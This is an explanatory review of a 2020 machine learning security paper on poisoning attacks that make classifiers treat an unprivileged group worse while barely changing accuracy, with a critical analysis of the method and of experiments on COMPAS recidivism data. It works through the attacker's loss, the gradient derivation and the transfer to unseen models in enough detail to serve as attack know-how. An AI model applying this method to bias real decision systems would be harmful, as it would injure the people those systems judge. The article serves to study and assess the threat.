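# "Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness" by David Solans, Battista Biggio and Carlos Castillo (2020)

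## The two ideas the paper joins: disparate impact and data poisoning

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a machine learning security paper by David Solans, Battista Biggio and Carlos Castillo, shows that an attacker who can add a limited number of examples to a model's training data can make the model treat one group of people worse than another. The model's overall accuracy changes much less, so a developer who checks only accuracy may not notice.

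Solans, Biggio and Castillo posted the paper online in April 2020 and presented it that September at ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining. Springer published it in the conference proceedings.

Biggio and Castillo came from different fields. Biggio, at the University of Cagliari, works on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defenses against them, and had been publishing on poisoning since 2012. Castillo, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, came from web mining and information retrieval. Castillo's biography at ICREA, a Catalan research institution, lists algorithmic fairness as their current focus, and by 2016 they were teaching tutorials on discrimination in data mining. Solans was Castillo's doctoral student. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Castillo and Caterina Calsamiglia as advisors of Solans's 2022 thesis,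 *Algorithmic Fairness in Practice*.

### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. In this paper the cases are mostly people, and the two categories are a favourable outcome, such as winning a scholarship, and an unfavourable one. A list of numbers, called features, describes each person, and a label records the person's true category. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its predictions fit the labels in a set of known cases.

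Developers usually hold back some of their data from training. They use validation data to compare versions of a model while they work on it, and test data to measure how well the finished model does on cases not used to build it. In their experiments with artificial data, Solans and colleagues used 50% of the cases for training, 30% for validation and 20% for testing. The attacker in these experiments also uses the validation data to check how well the poison is working. The attacker adds examples only to the training data, so any harm in the test results falls on people whose records were not changed.

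A classifier with two categories can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a favourable prediction for someone whose true label is unfavourable, and a false negative is the reverse. The false positive rate is the share of truly unfavourable cases that get a favourable prediction, and the false negative rate is the share of truly favourable cases that get an unfavourable one. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. It doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error or between groups of people, so this attack can make errors more unequal across groups without lowering accuracy much.

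### Disparate impact as a number

The statistical idea of disparate impact comes from law. A hiring practice can be unlawful because it shuts out far more candidates from one group than from another, even if the employer did not intend this. The doctrine began with the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

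To turn the idea into a measurement, Solans and colleagues divide people into a privileged group, p, and an unprivileged group, u. Their example is people without and with a disability. They then take the ratio of the rates at which the two groups receive favourable predictions:

D = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = u) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = p)

Here Ŷ is the predicted label, with 1 for the favourable outcome, and G is the person's group. D is 1 when both groups get the favourable outcome at the same rate. If 60% of privileged applicants and 30% of unprivileged applicants get the scholarship, D is 0.5. The usual threshold is 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US law against discrimination at work. Under this rule of thumb, a group has probably suffered disparate impact if its selection rate is less than four fifths of the other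 group's.

Solans and colleagues call the ratio itself "disparate impact", so they describe an attacker who makes discrimination worse as "minimizing disparate impact". This can confuse readers, and using the symbol D for the ratio avoids the problem.

The paper's graphs mostly show the demographic parity difference, a measure related to D. It subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so 0 is parity and −1 is the worst case for the unprivileged group. Both measures always show the same group as worse off, but one can show a large gap where the other shows a small one. If 2% of the privileged group and 1% of the unprivileged group get a favourable prediction, D is 0.5, far below the threshold, while the difference is only −0.01. If the rates are 90% and 80%, D is 0.89, above the threshold, while the difference is −0.10.

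Neither measure uses the true labels. Suppose 50 of 100 privileged people and 30 of 100 unprivileged people are truly qualified. A classifier that made no mistakes would have a D of 0.6 and fail the four-fifths rule. So a low D alone is not a sign of tampering, or even of error. An attack's effect on D is the change between a model trained on clean data and the same model trained on poisoned data, which is the comparison Solans and colleagues make.

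### How D can fall while accuracy stays put

An invented example shows why accuracy is such a poor alarm. Take two groups of 100 people, with 50 truly qualified people in each.

| | Unprivileged, before | Unprivileged, after | Privileged, before | Privileged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 34 | 40 | 46 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
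| True negatives | 40 | 46 | 40 | 34 |
| Favourable predictions | 50 | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| Correct predictions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Before the attack, each group gets 50 favourable predictions. After the attack, the unprivileged group gets 38 and the privileged group gets 62. D falls from 1 to 38/62, or about 0.61, and the demographic parity difference falls from 0 to −0.24. Accuracy stays at 80%.

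The errors have cancelled out. In the unprivileged group, six qualified people lose a favourable prediction, which adds six mistakes, but six unqualified people lose one too, which removes six. The reverse happens in the privileged group. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, so checking it separately for each would not reveal the attack either. The attack is visible in the error rates, because the false negative rate has risen from 20% to 32% in the unprivileged group and fallen to 8% in the privileged group. A qualified person in the unprivileged group is now four times as likely to be turned down as one in the privileged group.

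Real attacks are less tidy than this, and in the paper's experiments accuracy did suffer somewhat. But nothing in the arithmetic forces it to.

### Why the authors chose this measure

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, and Solans and colleagues give three reasons for aiming their attack at D.

The measure appears in the legal texts of certain countries, so using a model that fails it may create legal problems as well as statistical ones. The legal reason to care about the measure has weakened somewhat in the United States since the paper came out. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. However, Zheliabovskii (2026) reported in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not change the underlying statute or abolish private lawsuits. The attack does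 not depend on any legal threshold.

The authors also cite a comparative study by Friedler and colleagues, who found that fairness measures tend to move together in clusters. An attacker who lowers D should therefore worsen several other measures too. That is plausible, and in the example above the groups' error rates do diverge as D falls. But a correlation across ordinary models is weaker evidence about a deliberately poisoned one, so experiments should check whether the other measures also worsen.

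Their remaining reason for using disparate impact is that Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had used it in a well-known 2017 conference tutorial on fairness in machine learning, to illustrate the first of three historical goals behind fairness measures. The tutorial makes D a familiar choice but hardly makes it a better one.

### Data poisoning before 2020

The paper's idea of data poisoning goes back to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), who used the term in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* to mean injecting specially crafted examples into a model's training data. They thought this was the attack to worry about in practice, because an outsider usually cannot get into an existing training database but can often contribute to it. For instance, people who build malware detectors collect samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract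 attackers, so malware writers can influence the training data.

Their target was the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attack proceeds in small steps:

1. The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the label of the other.
2. The attacker retrains the classifier with this example included and measures its errors on validation data, using a penalty that grows as predictions get worse.
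3. The attacker calculates which small change to the example's features would raise that penalty fastest, and makes the change.
4. The attacker repeats the retraining and the adjustment until the penalty stops rising by any useful amount.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. In one case, the classifier had to distinguish 7s from 1s, and the attack started with a 7 labelled "1". It gradually straightened the lower part of the 7 until the image looked rather like a 1. In the runs they illustrate, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate after adding a mislabelled image without the adjustments.

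That is a startling result for one image, but the conditions favored the attack. The training sets held only 100 images, so one more was about 1% of the data. The attacker also knew the training data exactly, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case. Results varied a good deal between runs.

An attack of this kind aims to raise the total error rate, which need not make the model unfair. If both groups in the earlier example had ended up with 30 true positives and 20 false positives, accuracy would have fallen to 60%, which any developer would notice, but D would still be 1. Solans and colleagues kept the step-by-step method but replaced total error with a loss that grows as the two groups' outcomes move apart.

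### Who would do such a thing

Most work on algorithmic fairness up to 2020 took a well-meaning developer for granted. She has a model that may discriminate, she would like it not to, and researchers supply her with tools. Solans and colleagues challenge that assumption, and describe three situations in which it fails or does not help:

- The developer of a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes samples the training data in a discriminatory way, to bias the tool against a certain group.
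- A developer gathers training data from a public source such as an online survey, and a minority of ill-intentioned respondents poison it.
- Annotators, the people who assign labels to training examples, make systematic mistakes without any malice, for instance when they label images of people with a certain skin colour.

The survey is the closest match to the attack in the paper because respondents can add their own records but cannot alter anyone else's. However, they would seldom know the model or see the rest of the data, so they would have to work from a substitute.

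The dishonest developer fits the attack less well. Someone who controls the whole project has simpler ways to bias it, and a developer who samples unfairly is picking among real records, whereas the attack constructs artificial ones. The careless annotators are not optimising anything. Solans and colleagues offer their method here as a model of the worst case, to show how much damage a few wrong labels could do. It does not measure how much damage ordinary carelessness does, and it changes features as well as labels, which annotators do not.

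### The same tools, used to reduce unfairness

Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018) had already used poisoning to improve fairness rather than harm it. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, they adapted a poisoning attack on recommender systems so that the added examples, which they called "antidote" data, made recommendations fairer.

The systems Rastegarpanah and colleagues studied predict how a user would rate an item by giving every user and every item a short list of numbers and multiplying the two lists together. Antidote data are ratings from invented users. Retraining the system with these users included changes the items' numbers, which changes the predictions for all the real users. Rastegarpanah and colleagues chose a measure of harm, such as the difference in prediction error between two groups, and adjusted the invented ratings step by step to reduce it, keeping each rating within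 the range the system accepts. Invented users amounting to about 1% of the total typically improved polarization or fairness by around 50%.

The procedure works just as well in reverse. Rastegarpanah and colleagues point out that changing the sign of the adjustment step is enough to increase the chosen measure. Their method for making recommender systems fairer therefore already implied a way to make them less fair. Solans and colleagues built such an attack for classifiers and tested it as a threat, including against models that the attacker cannot see.

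Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, had also questioned the assumption that developers are benevolent. They objected that fairness research relies on service providers to implement its remedies, and so has little to offer when a provider is uncooperative or hostile. They proposed "protective optimization technologies", which the people affected by a system can use from outside, without the provider's consent, to correct its harms, shift them elsewhere or expose them. Their case studies include navigation apps that send drivers through residential areas and a credit-scoring model that judges loan applicants. Solans and colleagues note that this work uses the same kind of gradient-based optimisation as their own.

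Loan applicants who try to correct a bank's model from outside use the same method as attackers who try to bias it, which is to feed it carefully chosen data. A bank that defends itself by filtering out the attackers' data will probably also filter out data from many of these applicants.

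## What the attacker knows, wants and computes

The attack depends on assumptions about the attacker's abilities, knowledge and goal. The attacker wants to lower D without a large loss of accuracy.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot change or delete existing ones. The attacker chooses the features and label of each new example. Solans and colleagues impose one restriction, a box constraint that keeps every feature within the range of values seen in the training data. If the people in the data are aged 18 to 80, the attacker cannot add someone aged 150.

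This is a loose restriction. It applies to each feature separately, so it allows combinations that no real person would have, such as an 18-year-old with the longest criminal record in the data. It also allows fractional counts, such as 2.7 previous convictions. Solans and colleagues mention tighter restrictions, such as a limit on how far an example may move from its starting position, but leave them for future work. They wanted to know how much damage a barely constrained attack could do.

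Choosing the label is a significant privilege. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that attackers typically don't control the labels of training examples. A survey respondent who reports their own outcome does control the label, but if the label records whether the police arrested someone again, the attacker would have to forge an official record or get into the database.

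The attack method computes what the poisoned examples contain but not how many to add, as Ruiz Guinazu notes in *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a recent master's thesis that reruns the attack. The experimenter sets that number in advance.

### What the attacker knows

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features that describe each case, the learning algorithm, and the learned parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four.

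In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker knows which features the target model uses and can collect other data from the same distribution as the target's training data. The attacker trains a surrogate model on these data, prepares poisoned examples against the surrogate, and adds them to the target's training data. Solans and colleagues also assume that the attacker never queries the target to see its predictions.

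As in the earlier attack on support vector machines, the white-box setting is meant as a worst case. The search described below finds good poisoned examples but not necessarily the best ones, so a better search might do more harm.

The black-box setting is more realistic, but it still assumes that the attacker has many labelled records with the same features as the target's. These may be easy to get for criminal justice, where journalists and courts sometimes publish the data, but would be much harder to get for a bank's loans.

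### One optimisation inside another

The attacker wants to choose the poisoned example that does the most harm, but the harm depends on a model that somebody else will train. This makes the task a bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem depends on the solution to another.

Call the poisoned example's features x_c and its label y_c, which is +1 for the favourable outcome and −1 for the unfavourable one. Let T be the training data, V the attacker's validation data, and θ the model's parameters. The problem is then:

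maximise over x_c: A(x_c, y_c) = L(V, θ*)

where θ* minimises J(T ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, θ)

and x_lb ≤ x_c ≤ x_ub

In the second line, the developer trains the model as usual, finding the parameters θ* that minimise the objective J on all the training data, including the poisoned example. J combines a penalty for errors with a regularisation term that discourages extreme parameters. In the first line, the attacker tries to maximise the loss L, which measures how unfairly the trained model treats the people in V. The third line is the box constraint.

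For a linear classifier, the poisoned example affects L only by changing θ*. The harm comes from the developer correctly training a model on bad data. The attacker uses group membership only in V, to measure the harm, and the poisoned example's own group does not appear in the problem.

### The attacker's loss

The attacker can't simply replace L with −D, because D depends on counts of favourable predictions and so changes only when somebody's prediction flips from one category to the other. If a small change to the poisoned example flips nobody's prediction, D stays the same and the attacker can't tell from it which way to change the example.

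Solans and colleagues therefore use a smooth stand-in:

L = Σ ℓ(x_k, +1, θ) + (p/m) Σ ℓ(x_j, −1, θ)

The first sum runs over the p unprivileged people in the validation data, and the second over the m privileged people. Here p is the number of unprivileged people, although it stood for the privileged group in the definition of D. The function ℓ is an ordinary loss, which grows as a prediction moves away from the given label.

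The attacker labels every unprivileged person favourable and every privileged person unfavourable, whatever their true labels, and then tries to maximise the model's loss on these invented labels. A model that gets them wrong rejects unprivileged people and accepts privileged ones. Solans and colleagues describe this as maximising the difference between the two groups' mean losses, but the formula adds the losses, and the opposite labels have the effect of a minus sign. The weight p/m stops the larger group from dominating the total.

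An invented example shows how the loss behaves. Suppose V contains two unprivileged and four privileged people, so p/m is 0.5. The model gives each person a score s, and a score above 0 means a favourable prediction. The logistic loss for each person is ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is the invented label.

| Unprivileged scores | Privileged scores | Loss per unprivileged person | Loss per privileged person | Attacker's loss | D |
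|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 3.25 | 1 |
| −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.97 | 1.70 | 5.35 | 0 |
| +5 | +5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 10.03 | 1 |

In the first row everyone gets the favourable outcome, and the attacker's loss is 2 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 4 × 1.31, or about 3.25. In the second row the unprivileged scores have fallen below 0 and the privileged scores have risen. The loss increases to about 5.35, and D drops from 1 to 0, as the attacker intended.

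The third row shows that the stand-in is imperfect. Everyone has the same high score, so there is no disparity, yet the attacker's loss is nearly twice that in the second row. The logistic loss keeps growing as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong, so very high scores for privileged people can make it large even when unprivileged people score just as high. Lowering an unprivileged person's score or raising a privileged person's score always raises the attacker's loss. But a poisoned example shifts many scores at once, and the combined effect can raise the loss without lowering D.

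In an earlier attack that made a classifier mistake handwritten 8s for 3s, Muñoz-González and colleagues gave the validation examples the labels the attacker wanted and minimised the loss. Solans and colleagues give them the opposite labels and maximise it. The two approaches weight people differently. When the loss is maximised, an unprivileged person with a score of −3, whom the model already turns down, contributes about twenty times as much to the slope as one with a score of +3, whose prediction the attacker still needs to change. Minimising reverses this, so it seems better suited to lowering D, but Solans and colleagues do not compare the two.

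### Nothing in the formula protects accuracy

The loss L has no term that rewards correct predictions. It does not depend on the true labels of the validation data, so an attacker could compute it without knowing them. Solans and colleagues nevertheless say that they want to compromise fairness without significantly affecting accuracy, and they explain one of their results by "the attack's objective of maintaining accuracy".

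*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) restates the loss in the same form, again without an accuracy term. The paper's rival attack includes such a term, with an adjustable weight, but it rewards errors. An attacker who wanted to preserve accuracy would have to subtract a term like this.

So if accuracy holds up, that is an experimental result, not a guarantee of the method. It is reasonable to expect this when few training examples are poisoned, because the model still has to fit a large majority of clean ones. The attacker's desired prediction is also sometimes correct, as when the model rejects an unqualified person.

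However, the attack is hard to spot only while it succeeds in part. In the earlier example, with two groups of 100 people and half of each group qualified, accuracy was 80%. If the attacker fully optimized the loss, the model would accept every privileged person and reject every unprivileged one, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

### How one example moves the whole model

To improve the poisoned example, the attacker needs the gradient of A. This is a list of slopes, one for each feature, showing how fast the attacker's loss rises as that feature increases. The chain rule splits it into parts:

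∇A = ∇_x L + (∂θ*/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇_θ L

The first term is the direct effect of the poisoned example on the validation loss. For a linear classifier it is zero, because the example affects the predictions only through the parameters. The factor ∇_θ L, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters, is easy to compute. It is difficult to compute ∂θ*/∂x_c, which measures how the trained parameters change when the attacker moves the example.

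The attacker could find out by trial, nudging one feature, retraining the model, and repeating this for every other feature. But there is a quicker way. When training has converged, the parameters sit at the bottom of the training objective, where the slope is zero:

∇_θ J = 0

If the attacker moves the example slightly and the developer retrains, the parameters settle at a new bottom, where the slope is zero again. So the direct effect of the move on the slope and the effect of the change in the parameters must cancel out:

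∇_x∇_θ J + (∂θ*/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇²_θ J = 0

Here ∇_x∇_θ J measures how much the move disturbs the balance. The matrix ∇²_θ J, known as the Hessian, measures how sharply the training objective curves, and so how strongly the parameters resist being moved. Solving for the unknown part and putting it into the chain rule gives the gradient:

∇A = ∇_x L − (∇_x∇_θ J)(∇²_θ J)⁻¹ ∇_θ L

Suppose a much simpler learner estimates the mean of 100 numbers, 99 clean and one poisoned, by choosing the θ that minimises half the sum of the squared distances (θ − x_i)². The slope of this function is 100θ minus the sum of the numbers, and it is zero at the minimum. Increasing the poisoned number by 1 lowers the slope by 1, while increasing θ by 1 raises it by 100. To keep the slope at zero, θ must therefore rise by 1/100 for every unit that the poisoned number rises. If the attacker raises the number by 10, the estimate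 rises by 0.1.

If the attacker's loss rises by 3 for each unit of θ, moving the poisoned number by one unit raises the loss by 0.03. The attacker can calculate this without retraining anything. With 999 clean numbers, the effect would be a tenth as large because the extra data make the estimate less sensitive to any one number.

Biggio and colleagues had used the same reasoning for support vector machines, and Demontis and colleagues had derived the gradient for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns each score into a probability. Solans and colleagues could reuse most of this work and only had to replace ∇_θ L with the gradient of their own fairness loss.

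The method assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the solution changes smoothly as the example moves. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression, whose training objective has a single minimum, but much less so for neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues add that the time needed to compute and invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the memory with the square. The paper's data on offenders has 18 features, so a linear model has 19 parameters and its Hessian has 361 entries. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing the training steps backwards, which works even if training stops early. Solans and colleagues use the simpler method and apply it only to small models.

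### The search, step by step

The search follows the steps described earlier for support vector machines. The attacker flips the label of a randomly chosen example, then alternates between retraining the model and moving the example's features along the gradient, until the attacker's loss barely changes. The box constraint adds a step, in which the attacker moves any feature that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit.

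Demontis and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for attacks on accuracy, where it typically converged after about a hundred steps. It reaches a local maximum that depends on where it starts, and there may be a higher one elsewhere.

The attacker's search therefore depends heavily on its starting point. If it starts with an example that the model already classifies correctly, it will probably never begin to make progress. In logistic regression, an example pulls on the parameters in proportion to the model's error on it. If an example has a score of +5 and a label of +1, the model assigns the correct label a probability of over 99%, so the example exerts almost no pull and moving it slightly makes almost no difference. Flipping the label to −1 makes the pull about 150 times as strong.

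The problem is worse for support vector machines, because an example that lies safely on the correct side has no influence. Biggio and colleagues warned that an attack point can drift into this position and stall the search.

Solans and colleagues used the SecML software library for their experiments, and its poisoning code flips labels by default (Demontis and Biggio, *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.poisoning.c_attack_poisoning*). The code picks training examples at random, changes each one's label, and shifts its features by up to 0.001 before the search begins.

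To use more than one poisoned example, the attacker could optimise them all together, but that is a much larger problem, so Solans and colleagues optimise them one at a time. One option is to add the whole set at the start and go through it repeatedly, adjusting each example while the others stay fixed. A faster option is to add and optimise each example in turn, without going back to earlier ones. This usually gives worse results, because later examples change the model and may leave the earlier ones in positions that are no longer useful.

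SecML's default is a compromise that adds all the examples at the start but goes through them only once. With a hundred poisoned examples and a hundred steps for each, even this would mean retraining the model about 10,000 times, which is practical for logistic regression but not for a model that takes hours to train.

### What the attack looks like in two dimensions

Solans and colleagues illustrate the method on an artificial problem with two features, so every possible poisoned example can be plotted as a point on a map. They add a single example with a favourable label at each point in turn, retrain the model, and colour the point by the attacker's loss on one map and by D on the other.

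The maps have broadly the same shape, and the loss is high where D is low, but the loss map is smoother. The search climbs the loss to a point where D is also low. In the upper right corner, where the model already classifies favourable examples correctly, the loss map is flat, so an attack that started there would make no progress. The close match between the maps is good evidence that the stand-in works on this problem, but the third row of the table above shows that a mismatch is possible on other data.

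Another pair of pictures shows a logistic regression model before and after the attacker adds several poisoned examples, some with favourable labels and some with unfavourable ones. The line that separates favourable from unfavourable predictions tilts slightly, which puts more unprivileged people on the unfavourable side and more privileged people on the favourable side. Most people stay on the same side as before.

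### Using the poison on a model the attacker cannot see

A black-box attacker runs the same search on the surrogate model. Whether the resulting examples also harm the target depends largely on how similarly the two models respond to poison. For small changes to the poisoned example, Demontis and colleagues approximate the damage to the target, as a fraction of what a white-box attacker could achieve, by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. By this approximation, the attack does as much damage as a white-box attack when the gradients point the same way, half as much when they are 60 degrees apart, and none at 90 degrees.

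Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler models tend to make better surrogates. The loss of a complex model can change a lot when the attacker trains it on a different sample, so the search may find poisoning examples that work on the surrogate but not on the target. Logistic regression, which Solans and colleagues use as their surrogate, is simple and fairly stable. A strongly regularised target is also harder to poison, because it responds less to any single example.

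An attacker who can't query the target can't measure the angle and has to guess how similar the two models are. In experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues with attacks on accuracy, poison prepared on one linear classifier worked about as well on another, but less well on a small neural network.

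## What the experiments found and how far they support the claim

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on artificial data, where they could control how different the two groups were, and on records of criminal defendants in Florida. They show most results as curves and give few numbers, so the direction of an effect is usually clearer than its size.

### Artificial data

Solans and colleagues generated artificial data sets of 2,000 people each. Every person has two features and a randomly chosen label. The features of people with favourable labels scatter around the point (2, 2), and those of people with unfavourable labels around a second point. The distance between the two points, S, takes ten values, from 0 to 9.

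The experimenters assigned each person to a group based on their features. They rotated the features by an angle, then compared how likely the rotated point would be among favourable cases and among unfavourable ones. If it was four times as likely among favourable cases, the person had an 80% chance of being put in the privileged group. Because the features carry information about the group, a classifier can treat the groups differently without using group membership.

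Solans and colleagues describe S as the separation between groups in one caption and between classes in another. In their formula, S moves the two classes apart, and the groups separate as a result. A larger S also makes the labels easier to predict, so clean accuracy rises along with the disparity.

Half of each data set, or 1,000 people, went into training. For the black-box attack, the attacker trained a logistic regression surrogate on separate data with the same S. The results average ten runs of each attack.

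The poisoned models were more unequal than the clean ones at every value of S, and the effect was larger when S was large. Solans and colleagues call the effect on accuracy "moderate". They conclude that the attack can create a disparity as well as enlarge an existing one. The result at S = 0 gives some support for this, but the two classes still scatter differently around their shared centre there, so the clean model may not have been perfectly fair.

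The size of the effect is hard to judge for two reasons. Solans and colleagues do not say how many poisoned examples they added to the 1,000 clean ones, so we cannot tell how much harm each example did. They also describe the target as logistic regression "in the first setting" and a linear support vector machine "in the second scenario". If these are the white-box and black-box attacks, as the order of the text suggests, then the target model changed along with the attacker's knowledge, and either change could explain a difference between the two curves.

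### Errors in the two groups

The demographic parity difference ignores the true labels, so Solans and colleagues also report the average odds difference, which compares how the model errs in each group. It is the average of two gaps between the groups, one in the false positive rate (FPR) and the other in the true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly favourable cases that get a favourable prediction. They print it as:

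½[(FPR_p − FPR_u) + (TPR_p − TPR_u)]

They also call −1 the most unfair value, which does not fit the formula. In the earlier example with 200 people, the attack leaves the privileged group with an FPR of 0.32 and a TPR of 0.92, against 0.08 and 0.68 for the unprivileged group. The formula gives +0.24, although the unprivileged group is worse off. AIF360, a software library for measuring fairness, subtracts in the opposite order, which gives −0.24. The average odds plots for the Florida data have only negative values on their scales, so Solans and colleagues almost certainly used the same order as AIF360 in their calculations, and the misprint in the formula probably does not affect the results.

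Averaging the FPR and TPR gaps can also hide a problem. If the unprivileged group's FPR is 0.2 higher than the privileged group's and its TPR is 0.2 lower, the gaps cancel and the measure is 0, even though the model makes both kinds of error more often in the unprivileged group. For the artificial study, Solans and colleagues also plot each group's false positive and false negative rates, which would show this problem.

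The false positive rate of the privileged group rose, as the attacker intended, but the false negative rate of the unprivileged group unexpectedly fell. Qualified people in the unprivileged group were therefore turned down less often after the attack.

Solans and colleagues attribute this to an aim of maintaining accuracy, but the attacker's loss has no term for accuracy. A more likely explanation is that the poison raised the acceptance rate for both groups, but more for the privileged group. For example, if the rate rose from 40% to 45% for the unprivileged group and from 60% to 85% for the privileged group, the demographic parity difference would fall from −0.20 to −0.40, even though the unprivileged group received more favourable predictions. The attacker's loss allows for this, as the earlier table of scores and losses showed.

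If this is what happened, the attack on artificial data harmed the unprivileged group only relative to the privileged group. That would still matter where people compete for a fixed number of awards, such as scholarships, but less where the decision-maker can accept everyone who qualifies.

### The COMPAS data

The Florida records come from ProPublica, an American news organisation that investigated a risk assessment tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 2016 and concluded that it was biased against Black people. The data cover people whom Broward County screened with the tool in 2013 and 2014. According to *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018), the records include each person's gender, race, age, criminal history and COMPAS risk score, and whether the person reoffended within two years. *An Algorithmic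 Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) explains that reoffending here means a new arrest, excluding traffic and municipal ordinance violations.

Solans and colleagues used data on 6,167 of these people, with 18 features for each. They trained their own classifiers to predict who would be arrested again and poisoned those, rather than attacking the COMPAS tool itself. The favourable prediction is presumably that a person will not be arrested again.

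*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a mistake in how ProPublica processed the data. The mistake matters a good deal for estimates of how often defendants reoffend, but much less here, because the experiment measures the difference between clean and poisoned models that share the same original data.

Both the white-box and the black-box attack increased the disparity on COMPAS, and the effect grew with the number of poisoned examples. The attacks reduced accuracy less than fairness. The white-box attack followed a steady trend as the poisoning fraction rose, but the black-box attack became erratic above about 20%. It sometimes made the model even more unfair, but it also cut accuracy so sharply that a developer would easily notice.

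These are large amounts of poison. The plots are marked from 5% to 30%, and if half of the COMPAS records went into training, as in the artificial study, 5% is about 150 invented people and 20% is about 600. In their introduction, Solans and colleagues describe the harm that "a very limited amount of wrongly labeled samples" can do, which is hard to reconcile with that range. A group of dishonest survey respondents might manage 5%, but 20% would be difficult.

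A single poisoning example changes D very little, even in the paper's two-feature illustration. On the map of D described earlier, the colour scale runs only from about 0.165 to 0.174, so the attacker could move D by less than 0.01, and the model was already far below the 0.8 threshold. Over the same map, the attacker's loss more than doubles, from about 0.10 to 0.24. A large increase in the loss that the attacker maximises can therefore come with only a tiny change in D.

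On COMPAS, the attacks generally raised the false negative rate of the unprivileged group and the false positive rate of the privileged group. The model would more often wrongly flag unprivileged people as likely to be arrested again and wrongly clear privileged people. The attacker wants this pattern, but in the study on artificial data the attacks had the opposite effect on the unprivileged group's false negative rate. Solans and colleagues do not comment on this difference, and they omit the COMPAS figure for these rates "for brevity". The omission is unfortunate because these error rates are the clearest evidence of harm to the group under attack.

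### An attack on accuracy as a comparison

To check whether any poisoning attack makes a model less fair, Solans and colleagues also poisoned the logistic regression model on COMPAS with an earlier attack that targets accuracy. This attack affected fairness much less than their own did.

This is the most informative comparison in the paper because the two attacks differ mainly in what the attacker maximises. Both use gradients to adjust invented examples. The difference in their results is good evidence that maximising the fairness loss makes the poisoned examples increase disparity, and that the unfairness is not just a by-product of damaged training data.

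The experiments do not show how much of the harm comes from the gradient search. The search starts from real examples with flipped labels, which might do some of the harm before any adjustment. Solans and colleagues describe no baseline in which the attacker only adds flipped examples, although Biggio and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2012. Solans and colleagues also do not try a crude attack aimed at the groups, such as adding copies of unprivileged people with unfavourable labels and privileged people with favourable ones. If that worked equally well, an attacker would not need gradients, a surrogate model or much skill.

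### Other kinds of model

An attacker may not know what kind of model the developer will train. Solans and colleagues therefore used a logistic regression model to generate the poisoned data, added it to the COMPAS data used to train five other kinds of model, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Target model | How it decides | Effect of the poison on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, linear | A straight boundary with a wide margin | Strong |
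| Support vector machine, radial basis function | A curved boundary based on similarity to training examples | Strong |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | A bell curve for each feature in each class | Strong |
| Decision tree | A series of thresholds on single features | Limited |
| Random forest | A vote among many decision trees | Limited |

The result for the linear support vector machine is unsurprising, since that model draws the same kind of boundary as the surrogate, logistic regression. The results for naive Bayes and the support vector machine with a curved boundary are more impressive, because these models work quite differently from the surrogate.

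Solans and colleagues do not explain why the attack affected the tree models less. One plausible reason is that a tree can isolate unusual examples. If the poisoned examples are at the edges of the allowed ranges, the tree can put them in separate branches and leave its predictions for most people unchanged. In logistic regression, by contrast, each example influences parameters that affect everybody's score. A developer who chose a random forest would have some protection, but the attack still made both kinds of tree model somewhat less fair.

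The description does not make clear whether the surrogate and the targets were trained on the same data. If they were, the attacker in this experiment was missing only knowledge of the target's model type, and the results are weaker evidence about an outsider who has to collect other data.

### Is the attack hard to detect?

The argument for taking the attack seriously has three steps:

1. Adding poisoned examples increases the disparity between the groups.
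2. It changes overall accuracy much less.
3. The attack is therefore harder to detect.

The experiments support the claim about disparity fairly well for simple models. It held on artificial and real data, and for several kinds of classifier. However, Solans and colleagues report only averages, not how much the runs varied or whether the differences were statistically significant. A 2026 re-test by Ruiz Guinazu found no significant effect on ordinary logistic regression.

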